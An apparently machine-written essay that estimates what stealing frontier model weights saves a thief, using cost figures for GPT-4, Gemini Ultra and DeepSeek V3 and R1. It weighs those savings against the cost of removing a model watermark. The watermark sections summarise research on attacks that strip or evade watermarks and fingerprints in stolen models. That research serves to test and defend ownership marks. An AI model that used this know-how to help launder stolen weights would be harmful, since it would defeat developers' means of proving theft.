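# Estimating what a thief saves by stealing frontier model weights

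## What weight theft spares the thief and what a watermark must outweigh

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its abilities come from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and the developer stores in a file. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take large amounts of computing, data and skilled labour to make. Copying the file takes very little of any of these, so companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep its weights secret.

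A thief who obtains the file skips much of the work, but not all of it. The amount skipped affects how much protection the weights deserve and what a court might award their owner. It also matters for a technical defence called a watermark, a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the owner later prove where a copy came from. A thief can try to remove the mark, and whether the computing, data and lost model quality this takes are a large or small burden depends on how much the theft saved.

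### From raw text to a finished model

Companies publish little about how they build their best closed models, but fully open projects document nearly every step. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, does this for a family of six models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights.

Developing a model starts with data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, describes how developers gather web text, books, academic papers and specialised material, and then process it. The K2 Team also generated synthetic text, which makes up about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data.

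Developers test their choices on small models first, because the main training run uses most of the computing and a bad choice discovered halfway through is expensive. The K2 Team fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) across several model sizes, and chose its data mixture by forecasting how candidate mixtures would score at full scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open model family, describes a set of tests that its developers assembled so that small models could guide the same sort of decision.

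The next step is pretraining, the first and longest training stage. The model predicts the next token throughout many passages, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The K2 flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Many developers then add a stage called midtraining, which uses more carefully chosen data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that midtraining falls between pretraining and post-training in size, and that post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining data. The K2 flagship's midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens and increased the length of training passages from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

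Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its flagship, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. The whole stage took 13.3 days of running time. The team tested throughout, used the findings to guide later data and training, and ran safety checks near the end.

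The final training run is the computation that produced the released model, and it includes pretraining, midtraining and post-training. A published figure for the final training run may cover only pretraining, so it is worth checking what the source included.

### What the file holds and what it lacks

The K2 Team released everything from its project, and the weights are a small part of it. The flagship model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, while the training data released for the model family takes up 21.6 terabytes, nearly thirty times as much. The team also lists 17 code repositories, the logs of 58 training runs and 380 intermediate snapshots. A thief who copied only the final weights would have a working flagship model but none of the data, code, logs or snapshots. *Olmo 3* likewise offers its 9 trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text as a separate item.

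The weights reflect the effect of most of the missing items. The file contains what the model learned from the training data, though not the data itself. The weights also benefit from a learning rate chosen through small experiments, but the file doesn't record the nine other settings that might have failed first. Testing affects the weights too, through the corrections it prompted.

The value of the theft depends on what the thief wants to do next. A thief who wants to use the model as it stands avoids almost all of the development work, but one who wants to train a successor must still buy or rebuild the data, the training code and the judgement of the people who ran the project. Both need chips, because a model of this size runs on servers with several processors working together.

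### Marks in the weights

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which owners want model watermarks. A private model may leak through an employee or a cyberattack, as a Mistral model did through a partner's employee in 2024, or somebody may redistribute an openly licensed model in breach of its terms. A watermark prevents neither. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) explains that owners use the watermark afterwards, when they find a suspicious model and want to show whose it is.

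Boenisch distinguishes two ways to watermark a model. The owner can write a string of bits into the weights, but checking for it may require the suspect's weights file. Or the owner can train the model to give unusual answers to a secret list of inputs, then send those inputs to the suspect's service as an ordinary customer. The second method suits theft better because a thief is unlikely to hand over the file. Either kind of watermark must preserve the model's quality, survive changes to the weights, and not falsely identify other models as stolen.

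A text watermark is different, at least in principle, because it marks what a model writes so that readers can tell machine text from human text. The two overlap in schemes such as *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), which alters the last layer of the weights so that the model slightly favours certain words, depending on the context. The owner keeps the unaltered layer private and checks a text by comparing how probable it is under the marked and unmarked versions. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, this check caught at least 99% of marked ones. The mark also resisted further training better than earlier schemes did.

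Watermarks generally have a poor record of survival, however. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that no existing watermark for open models stayed detectable after common modifications such as merging or further training. In *SoK* (2021), Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers against a wide range of attacks, and none withstood them all.

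### Why retraining is the yardstick

No watermark can prevent an adversary from getting an accurate, unmarked model, because the adversary "can always train a new model from scratch" (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* therefore limits the adversary's running time when it formally defines a mark that is hard to remove. Roughly, suppose some procedure turns the marked model into an accurate unmarked one within time *t*. The mark counts as persistent if the same procedure, started from any other model, would have reached the same accuracy within *t*. A thief who removes such a mark loses the entire head start that the stolen weights provided.

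*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) limits the adversary's knowledge instead. In its security game, the owner marks a model and hands it over, and the adversary wins by returning an unmarked version whose loss of quality stays below a chosen threshold. A mark is unremovable if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning. The proof requires the adversary to be uncertain about what high-quality text looks like, because an adversary who knew enough could train its own model without the stolen one.

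Trying to remove this watermark can make the stolen model worse. In tests on two small models, the strongest attack that Christ and colleagues tried had to drive a quality score down to 0 out of 100 before the detection rate fell to half. That result covers only the attacks they tried. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the scheme favours the same words in every context, which leaves it open to reverse engineering.

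Lukas and colleagues call a removal attack efficient when it needs few resources compared with retraining from scratch. In *PoLO*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) go further. They assume that any attack needing as much computation as honest training is irrational, and they count it as failed. Their rule covers only computation and presupposes a marketplace that refuses unmarked models. They also set aside grey markets and internal theft, which are large exclusions for frontier weights because an insider with a copy of the file is one of the obvious dangers.

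*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) quotes an earlier argument by Guo and Potkonjak that an attacker with the resources to get around a watermark would have built their own model. The paper objects that this argument leaves out the data, which can cost about as much to prepare as the model does to train, and which a thief doesn't have to prepare. The paper's own method for removing watermarks took roughly as long as training a network but needed none of the owner's labelled data, so the thief still saved by stealing.

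Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *REFIT*, turned the objection into an assumption that a thief with enough data to train a good model is generally less motivated to risk stealing one and removing its watermark. Boenisch repeated this in her survey. More recently, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, similarly ruled out attacks in which the thief already has another model of equal quality, since that "defeats the purpose of stealing".

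The remark is right about a thief who lacks only data. It applies less well to one who has plenty of text but no chips, or who has both but is two years behind. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) gives a longer list of what an illicit user may lack, which includes training data, expertise, time and computing power. It also includes people who could pay the owner's fees but would rather not. Theft makes up for each of these shortages, so a measure based only on computation or only on data leaves out the others.

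### Adding up the saving

Putting the shortages into one sum gives:

**Saving = final training run + experiments + data + staff + value of time − what the thief must still pay**

Experiments covers the computing used in trials and failed runs, and staff covers the pay of the people who did the work. The value of time is what it is worth to the thief to have the model now instead of spending months building it. The owner's accounts don't include this value, because the owner had to wait.

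The deduction from the saving covers the cost of the theft and whatever the thief still needs besides the weights, such as engineers to get the model running and data for any further training. Both the thief and a developer who trained a model honestly must pay for chips to serve customers, so the deduction includes those chips only if the honest developer's bill does too.

The terms can be priced in more than one way. *Historical cost* is what the owner spent to make the model. *Replacement cost* is what a particular thief would have to spend today to get an equally capable model without stealing. *Joint cost* is spending that serves several models, so it can't all be assigned to any one of them.

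A hypothetical developer has two models. The final training run cost 40 units for the large model and 10 for the small one. The developer also spent 30 on experiments that informed both models and 20 on a dataset used for both, which brings total spending to 100. The experiments and dataset are joint costs of 50 units. If each model bears half of them, the historical cost of the large model is 65. If the models share them in proportion to the cost of their final runs, it is 80. Both figures are valid because the split is an accounting convention.

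Suppose the price of computing has halved since then, while the price of data hasn't changed. Two thieves want the large model, and the second already owns an equally good dataset.

| Item | Owner spent | First thief would pay today | Second thief would pay today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, large model | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Experiments (joint) | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Data (joint) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 55 | 35 |

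These columns include the joint costs in full, because a thief who wants only the large model still needs a complete dataset and a complete set of experiments. The replacement cost is therefore 55 for the first thief and 35 for the second, even though both would take the same file. Stealing both models would add only 5 units to the replacement cost, for the small model's final run at today's prices, because the experiments and data only have to be paid for once. If each thief must still spend 5 to get the large model working, and time has no value to either, the first saves 50 and the second saves 30.

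Double counting can inflate such a sum in two places, post-training and data. The cost of the final training run usually includes post-training already, so adding a separate line for reinforcement learning to the cost of a full final run counts it twice. Developers who generate synthetic text with language models also spend money on chips to do it. That spending may be recorded under data or under *development compute*, meaning all computing for research and development, from experiments and failed runs to the final training runs. Adding a full data budget to a full compute budget can therefore count the same chips twice. Because development compute includes the final run, that run must also be subtracted before the remainder can be used as an estimate for experiments.

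A watermark deters a thief only if removing it costs at least as much as the thief saves by stealing the weights. In the invented case, a watermark that costs 40 units to remove would deter the second thief, who saves 30, but the first would still gain 10. The 40 units include computing, data and lost quality, with the lost quality valued at what the thief would pay to get the undamaged model back.

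A watermark that meets the test may still not deter theft, because the thief may never need to remove it. Boenisch observes that a stolen model used secretly, with no outside access, will probably escape notice. Even an enormous removal cost would not deter a thief who uses the model this way.

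## What GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost to develop

Most AI companies keep the cost of their models private, so outsiders have to estimate it from chip counts, hardware prices and author lists. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues published the first detailed public estimates of this kind in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They estimated the cost of the final training runs for 41 models from 2015 to 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. They also estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), OPT-175B (Meta's 2022 attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind, 2023).

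### Three prices for one run

Chips can still be used after a training run ends, so the team's preferred method counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus the cost of electricity. This total is called the amortized cost.

The calculation starts with the price of a chip. It adds the rest of the server, which typically brings the price to 1.64 times that of the chip alone, and then multiplies by 1.23 for the network between servers. Hardware loses value because newer chips do more work per dollar, and the team put this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. Two formulas follow:

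**Value at start of run = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × age of hardware in years)**

**Amortized cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + electricity**

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. The 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. It is slightly higher than 28% because the formula treats the loss as linear, which makes little difference over a run of a few months.

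Nvidia's A100, a common training chip in the GPT-4 period, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Including its share of the server and network, each chip cost roughly $30,600. If a training run starts when the hardware is a year old, the hardware is worth about $22,200 and each hour of use costs 82 cents per chip. A million GPU-hours would cost $820,000 before electricity.

The electricity bill is the product of five numbers:

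**Electricity = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × share of rated power drawn × data centre overhead × chip-hours**

The team assumed that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average. Cooling and power distribution add another 10% to 25%. Electricity averaged 9% of the amortized cost across the models studied, while the chips made up 44%.

The second method is much simpler:

**Rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours**

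Cloud companies charge a flat rate that already covers electricity and networking, according to the team's summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). Listed rates can be well above what large customers pay, so the team used the rate for a three-year commitment. Even so, the rental estimates were about twice as high as the amortized ones on average. For GPT-4, the amortized estimate is $41 million and the rental estimate is $78 million, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by More than 4,300% Since 2020*. Cottier and colleagues round the amortized estimate to $40 million.

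Buying the hardware for GPT-4's training run would have cost far more, about $800 million, because a run uses up only a small part of the hardware's life. By the formulas above, a three-month run on year-old hardware uses up about 6% of the purchase price.

These figures are rough. The team's 90% range for an amortized estimate on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central value, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The estimate of the purchase price involves fewer unknowns and should be accurate within a factor of two.

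The team checked its methods against two open projects. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, had a grant of about 3 million euros, and its final run used 37% of the project's energy. That implies the run cost about $1.2 million, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million and an amortized estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The amortized estimate was low both times, but these are only two cases, and GPT-4's run used about fifty times as much computing as OPT-175B's.

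### Which price a thief avoids

A thief who would otherwise rent chips saves the rental price, which is close to $78 million for GPT-4's final training run. This is the simplest case, because the thief would have received a bill for that amount.

For a thief who owns enough chips, the saving depends on what else the chips could be doing. If they would otherwise sit idle, stealing the model saves only the electricity, because hardware loses value as newer chips appear whether or not it is used. That saving is about $4 million if electricity's share of GPT-4's cost was near the average. If the chips could be serving customers or training something else, the theft frees them for that work, and the rental price is a better guide to the saving. The amortized $40 million fits an owner who could sell the chips instead of keeping them for the training run. It is a good estimate of historical cost,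 but it can be too high or too low for a particular thief.

Some thieves have the money but neither own enough chips nor can rent them, so they would have to buy a cluster. They would need the $800 million up front, but would recover most of it if they later sold the hardware or used it for other work. Their actual cost would be the hardware's loss in value plus interest, which Cottier and colleagues leave out. The money they need up front is therefore much larger than what they would eventually save by stealing the weights.

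A thief who can't get the chips at all, for instance because of export controls, can't develop the model without stealing it, so there is no development cost to estimate. The model's value to that thief limits the saving instead, and it may be more or less than $800 million. Such a thief may also struggle to remove a watermark, because a removal method that needs a tenth of the original computing still requires many chips, even if its dollar cost seems low.

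Gemini Ultra's cost depends even more on who is paying. Its final training run used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4's, yet its amortized cost estimate is lower, at $30 million. Cottier and colleagues give two reasons. Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs, which avoided the large markup on GPUs. The chips had also been available for about two years, so the formula had already written off roughly half their value.

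Google has never sold TPUs, so the team had to estimate what each one costs the company. It put the manufacturing cost at about $2,200 and the price of a GPU with the same performance at about $12,100, then took the geometric mean, about $5,200. A thief without Google's chip business would have to pay nearer the higher price, or rent. Gemini Ultra's training run cost $191 million at rental prices, according to Voronoi's *Google's Gemini Ultra Cost $191M to Develop*, which draws on Stanford's 2024 AI Index. Replicating the run on rented chips would therefore cost a thief about six times what it cost Google.

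Replacement cost also falls as hardware improves, so a thief who steals an old model saves much less than its owner spent. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from Epoch AI, the research institute where several of the paper's authors worked, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, repeating GPT-4's run in late 2026 would cost about a quarter of what it cost in early 2023, even with no improvement in training methods.

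### Adding experiments and staff

The third method covers the whole of development:

**Development cost = cost of final run × development multiple + staff**

The team had no records of the experiments behind GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so it assumed a development multiple with a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. The median of 2.2 means that for every dollar of computing in the final run, the developer spent another $1.20 on experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning.

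The paper's appendix gives the evidence for this range. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used 14% as much computing as the main run, so the multiple is at least 1.14 before counting failures or other experiments. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their computing on smaller models, which implies a multiple of about 2.7. Meta's team estimated that the total cost of OPT-175B was roughly twice that of its largest run. A separate account of Meta's AI computing put experimentation at half the amount used for training, a multiple of 1.5, though it counted some retraining and tuning as training. The upper limit of 4 is a judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the main run.

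None of this evidence comes from a frontier model later than GPT-3, and the open projects had less reason to explore, since OPT-175B set out to replicate a known model. The multiple is higher in evidence from 2025 and 2026, including Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending and Denain and Wu's work on the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The totals based on a multiple of 2.2 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

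Staff costs come from a second product:

**Staff = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development**

Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper: 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For all but Gemini Ultra, they assumed that each contributor spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the model, with a median of 20%. Their yearly pay figures, taken from two salary websites, ranged from $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000, including equity (company shares), taxes and benefits. At the median time and pay, GPT-4's 284 contributors cost about $19 million per year of development. The count leaves out operations staff and data centre employees.

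Staff made up 29% to 49% of total development cost across the four models with equity included, and 19% to 33% without it. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, partly because computing cost Google so little and partly because the model had so many contributors. The researchers who estimated these costs assumed that 428 of the contributors had spent only about 1% of their time on the model, and still thought their staff estimate might be too high.

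The figure that includes equity is a better estimate of replacement cost, because a thief who built the model instead of stealing it would have to match the pay of the people who developed it. It reflects pay before Meta's 2025 hiring drive, which pushed offers to leading researchers much higher.

The paper puts hardware costs over all of development at $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. For the other two models, the hardware cost in the table below is the amortized cost of the final training run multiplied by 2.2. The totals are calculated from the cost shares that the paper reports for hardware and staff.

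| Model | Final run, amortized | Computing for whole development | Total with staff and equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $2 million | $4 million | $6–9 million |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $2–3 million |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $90 million | $140–190 million |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $66 million | about $130 million |

These ranges reflect only the spread in the reported shares, so the real uncertainty is much wider. They are consistent with the team's statement that total costs at the frontier had already passed $100 million.

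The table uses the owner's amortized prices. A thief who had to rent chips for GPT-4's experiments as well as its final training run would pay about $170 million for computing, and staff costs would bring the total to more than $200 million. Neither figure includes the cost of buying training data, which the team didn't try to estimate. Post-training isn't listed separately because the development multiple already covers fine-tuning.

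### The billion-dollar run

Across the 41 models, the amortized cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating the cost from rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5. Cottier and colleagues applied the 2.4 growth rate to GPT-4's cost of $40 million and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

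With that date a few weeks away, no published estimate has reached $1 billion. The highest and newest entry in Epoch AI's table of training costs is $500 million in 2023 dollars, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and likewise finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4.

Costs rose unevenly from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The most expensive 2024 model in the table, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, cost $50 million, compared with the roughly $130 million expected if costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year from GPT-4. A year later, Grok 4 cost well above the $305 million that the same trend predicted for its release date.

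A faster trend fits Grok 4 better. When the team left out models trained on TPUs, whose prices it had to guess, the estimated growth in training costs rose to about 3 times a year, which predicts $510 million for July 2025. One model isn't enough to establish the rate, but Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. It also estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. These rates are consistent. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, fivefold growth in computing would raise costs roughly 3.4-fold.

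Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected costs to reach $1 billion much sooner. In TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, he predicted that the systems due later in 2024 would cost around that much to develop, and the article suggested that the next generation might cost $10 billion. His $1 billion figure was far too high for final training runs, but it may have been closer for development as a whole, which is what TIME's wording describes.

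The best candidate for a billion-dollar run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line. Neither article gives the run's cost or length.

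If 100,000 GPUs ran for three months, they would use 216 million GPU-hours, and the run would cost more than $1 billion at rental prices above $4.63 per GPU-hour. For the amortized cost to pass $1 billion, each GPU would have to be worth about $126,000 at the start, including its share of the server and network, which is about four times the A100 figure worked out earlier. A run twice as long would halve both thresholds. Astra's run could therefore cost a thief who rents GPUs $1 billion and cost OpenAI considerably less.

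The most expensive run doesn't always produce the model a thief would most want. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new post-training methods let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 and still get better results on many useful tasks. In the article's rough example, a developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The $200 million is illustrative, since a note to the article suggests that GPT-4.5's run cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

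GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.5 for many purposes, although its final training run probably cost less. Stealing GPT-5 could still have saved a thief at least as much. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

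## DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollar training run

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 and put the cost of its final training run at $5.576 million. DeepSeek also published the GPU-hours, whereas outsiders had to estimate the computing behind GPT-4. A month later many people mistook the $5.576 million for the whole cost of creating a frontier model. Anyone can download V3's weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but the published numbers make V3 a useful case for estimating what a thief would save if the weights were secret.

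### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, which greatly reduces the computation it needs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections, designed to comply with US export controls. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days, so pretraining lasted a little under two months. DeepSeek then extended the length of text the model can handle to 128,000 tokens and finished with post-training.

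| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states directly after the total that the figure covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

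The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, but it is reasonable. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* puts the market price of an H100 at $30,000. With the allowances for servers, networking and loss of value that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4, a chip at that price costs about $2.20 an hour when new and $1.60 when a year old. At those rates, V3's run would have cost between $4.5 million and $6.2 million before electricity.

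Some readers doubted the GPU-hours instead. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked them with a standard approximation:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × weights active per token × tokens**

For V3 this gives about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H800 can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ a second at the low numerical precision DeepSeek used, so the reported hours imply that the chips ran at 23% of their peak speed. That is unimpressive, and Epoch AI found the number of hours, if anything, puzzlingly high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a rule of thumb for the amount of training data instead of DeepSeek's own token count and still arrived at 2.5 million GPU-hours. Both checks suggest that DeepSeek reported this run honestly, but they can't detect other runs that the company left out.

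The post-training entry is surprisingly small, at 0.2% of the total. This is partly because DeepSeek used a model from its separate R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 GPU-hours don't include the computing used to make that model. *Olmo 3* cites the $5.576 million as an example of pricing a model by its GPU-hours, and notes that pretraining hours alone leave out the computing used for post-training and for testing the model between stages.

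### The $294,000 for R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by applying reinforcement learning to the V3 base model (V3 before post-training). DeepSeek did not disclose R1's cost until September 2025, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, also includes the breakdown. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason without human examples, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Those runs took 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating training examples took another 5,000. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000. Epoch AI's guess before the disclosure, about $1 million, was higher mainly because Epoch had to assume how many answers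 the model generated at each step.

The $294,000 for training R1 excludes the V3 base model, which cost about 19 times as much. It also excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, using a model with 30 billion weights. Training V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million in total, so a thief who could repeat both runs would save only slightly more by stealing R1 than by stealing V3.

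### How a training bill became the price of a model

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on published tests, and its release drew attention to the cost figure for V3. CTV News later reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* that investors sold technology shares because they feared cheap Chinese models would threaten the dominance of companies such as Nvidia. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that $5.6 million was one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models.

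At that ratio, a comparable model would cost $280 million, several times the $78 million rental estimate for GPT-4's final run. That figure is closer to what a developer might spend on a whole project, including experiments and staff. Much of the public discussion likewise compared the cost of one DeepSeek run with everything its American rivals were spending.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered a fairer comparison in an essay reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's run was four to nine times cheaper. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for chip export controls, but he still conceded a large difference. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more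 chip sanctions* added that DeepSeek hadn't rented its servers and had done more than one run.

The same confusion arose over the $294,000 figure for R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared that figure with Amodei's forecast that a new model could one day cost $100 billion, and reported that DeepSeek had made an industry-leading model "on a pittance".

### What the company spent

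In the best-known reply, SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put total server investment at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs over its history. They also counted about 150 employees and reported pay offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates.

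These estimates come from the firm's own model of chip supply, and the article shows few of the calculations. The total is uncertain enough that Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* reported it as $1.3 billion. Patel and colleagues also guessed that DeepSeek had not disclosed the computing behind R1 because doing so would reveal a larger stock of GPUs. That guess now looks wrong, because the eventual disclosure described two short runs on 512 GPUs.

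Even if the hardware estimate is right, it doesn't give the cost of V3. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. In a year, 50,000 GPUs provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's final run would have used 0.6% of them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and trains open models, tried to estimate the project's cost two weeks after V3 came out, before the sell-off. He thought DeepSeek's pretraining experiments had probably used two to four times as much computing as the published run. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 before it was happy with the post-training recipe. His multiple for DeepSeek is a guess informed by his experience of this kind of work.

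Interconnects also put the cost of a year of operations at DeepSeek closer to $500 million, with wide error bars because Lambert didn't know the cost of doing business in China. This estimate doesn't independently support SemiAnalysis's, since Lambert drew on the firm's GPU count and its approach to ownership costs. It also includes spending on everything the company does besides the training run.

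The evidence on staff costs is better. Lambert counts 139 technical authors on V3's report, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. If all 139 worked on V3 for a year at those rates, they cost $14 million to $28 million. The true figure could be higher because senior staff earn more, or lower because some authors surely spent part of the year on other projects.

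### Two thieves and one file

Suppose some engineers leave DeepSeek with copies of its training code and data, but not the weights. They know how to train the model, so they can rent chips and repeat the run for $5.6 million. Stealing the weights would save them only that money and two months of waiting. This estimate assumes that their run would go as smoothly as the original, in which DeepSeek never had to restart from an earlier snapshot.

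An outsider with a comparable budget has none of these things. The outsider needs people who can design the model, and enough computing power for them to test which designs work. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing just one part of DeepSeek's design, a method for reducing the memory a model uses while it writes. Stealing the weights spares the outsider all of this work.

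| Item | Former engineers with code and data | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| Experiments, at 2 to 4 times the run | 0 | $11–22 million |
| Staff, 139 people for a year | 0 | $14–28 million |
| Data | 0 | not priced |
| Total | $5.6 million | $31–56 million, plus data |

The outsider saves roughly five to ten times as much from the same file as the former engineers do. The cost of experiments is the least reliable estimate. Using the median multiple that Cottier and colleagues assumed would lower it to $7 million and the bottom of the range to about $26 million. Including the cost of data would raise the range, because not all of the data is free. DeepSeek's model card for V4, the successor to V3, lists licensed data alongside public text from the internet.

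The outsider could also skip the research and train a bigger, less efficient model by established methods. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. V3 outperformed it, so an outsider who tried to match V3 through computing alone would have paid more than the top of the range in the table. That makes a saving in the tens of millions of dollars more plausible.

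These figures apply to an outsider at the end of 2024. DeepSeek's report has since made much of the recipe public, and Lambert thought the report was probably more valuable than the weights, which are too large for most people to run. But DeepSeek did not release its data or training code. If it had, he argued, the $5.5 million figure would have been true at face value.

An outsider with no chips or organisation needs much more money up front. At the H100 price above, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs with its servers and network would cost about $124 million, and Lambert's $500 million is a rough guide to the cost of running a company like DeepSeek for a year. This money buys the ability to make models like V3, which is worth more than a single model because the chips and the team remain after the run and can make a successor.

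Little of that spending counts towards the saving, so $500 million is a poor estimate of what the theft saves and $1.6 billion is a worse one. A thief who only wants V3 could have rented the chips instead, and one who wants to train a successor must build the laboratory anyway. A watermark that cost $10 million to remove would deter the former engineers, but the outsider would gladly pay to remove it.

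### DeepSeek-V4 and other recent disclosures

DeepSeek published less about the cost of V4. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no cost table, unlike the V3 report's introduction. The account of pretraining gives model sizes, token counts and learning rates, but no GPU-hours, prices or statement of what a total would exclude.

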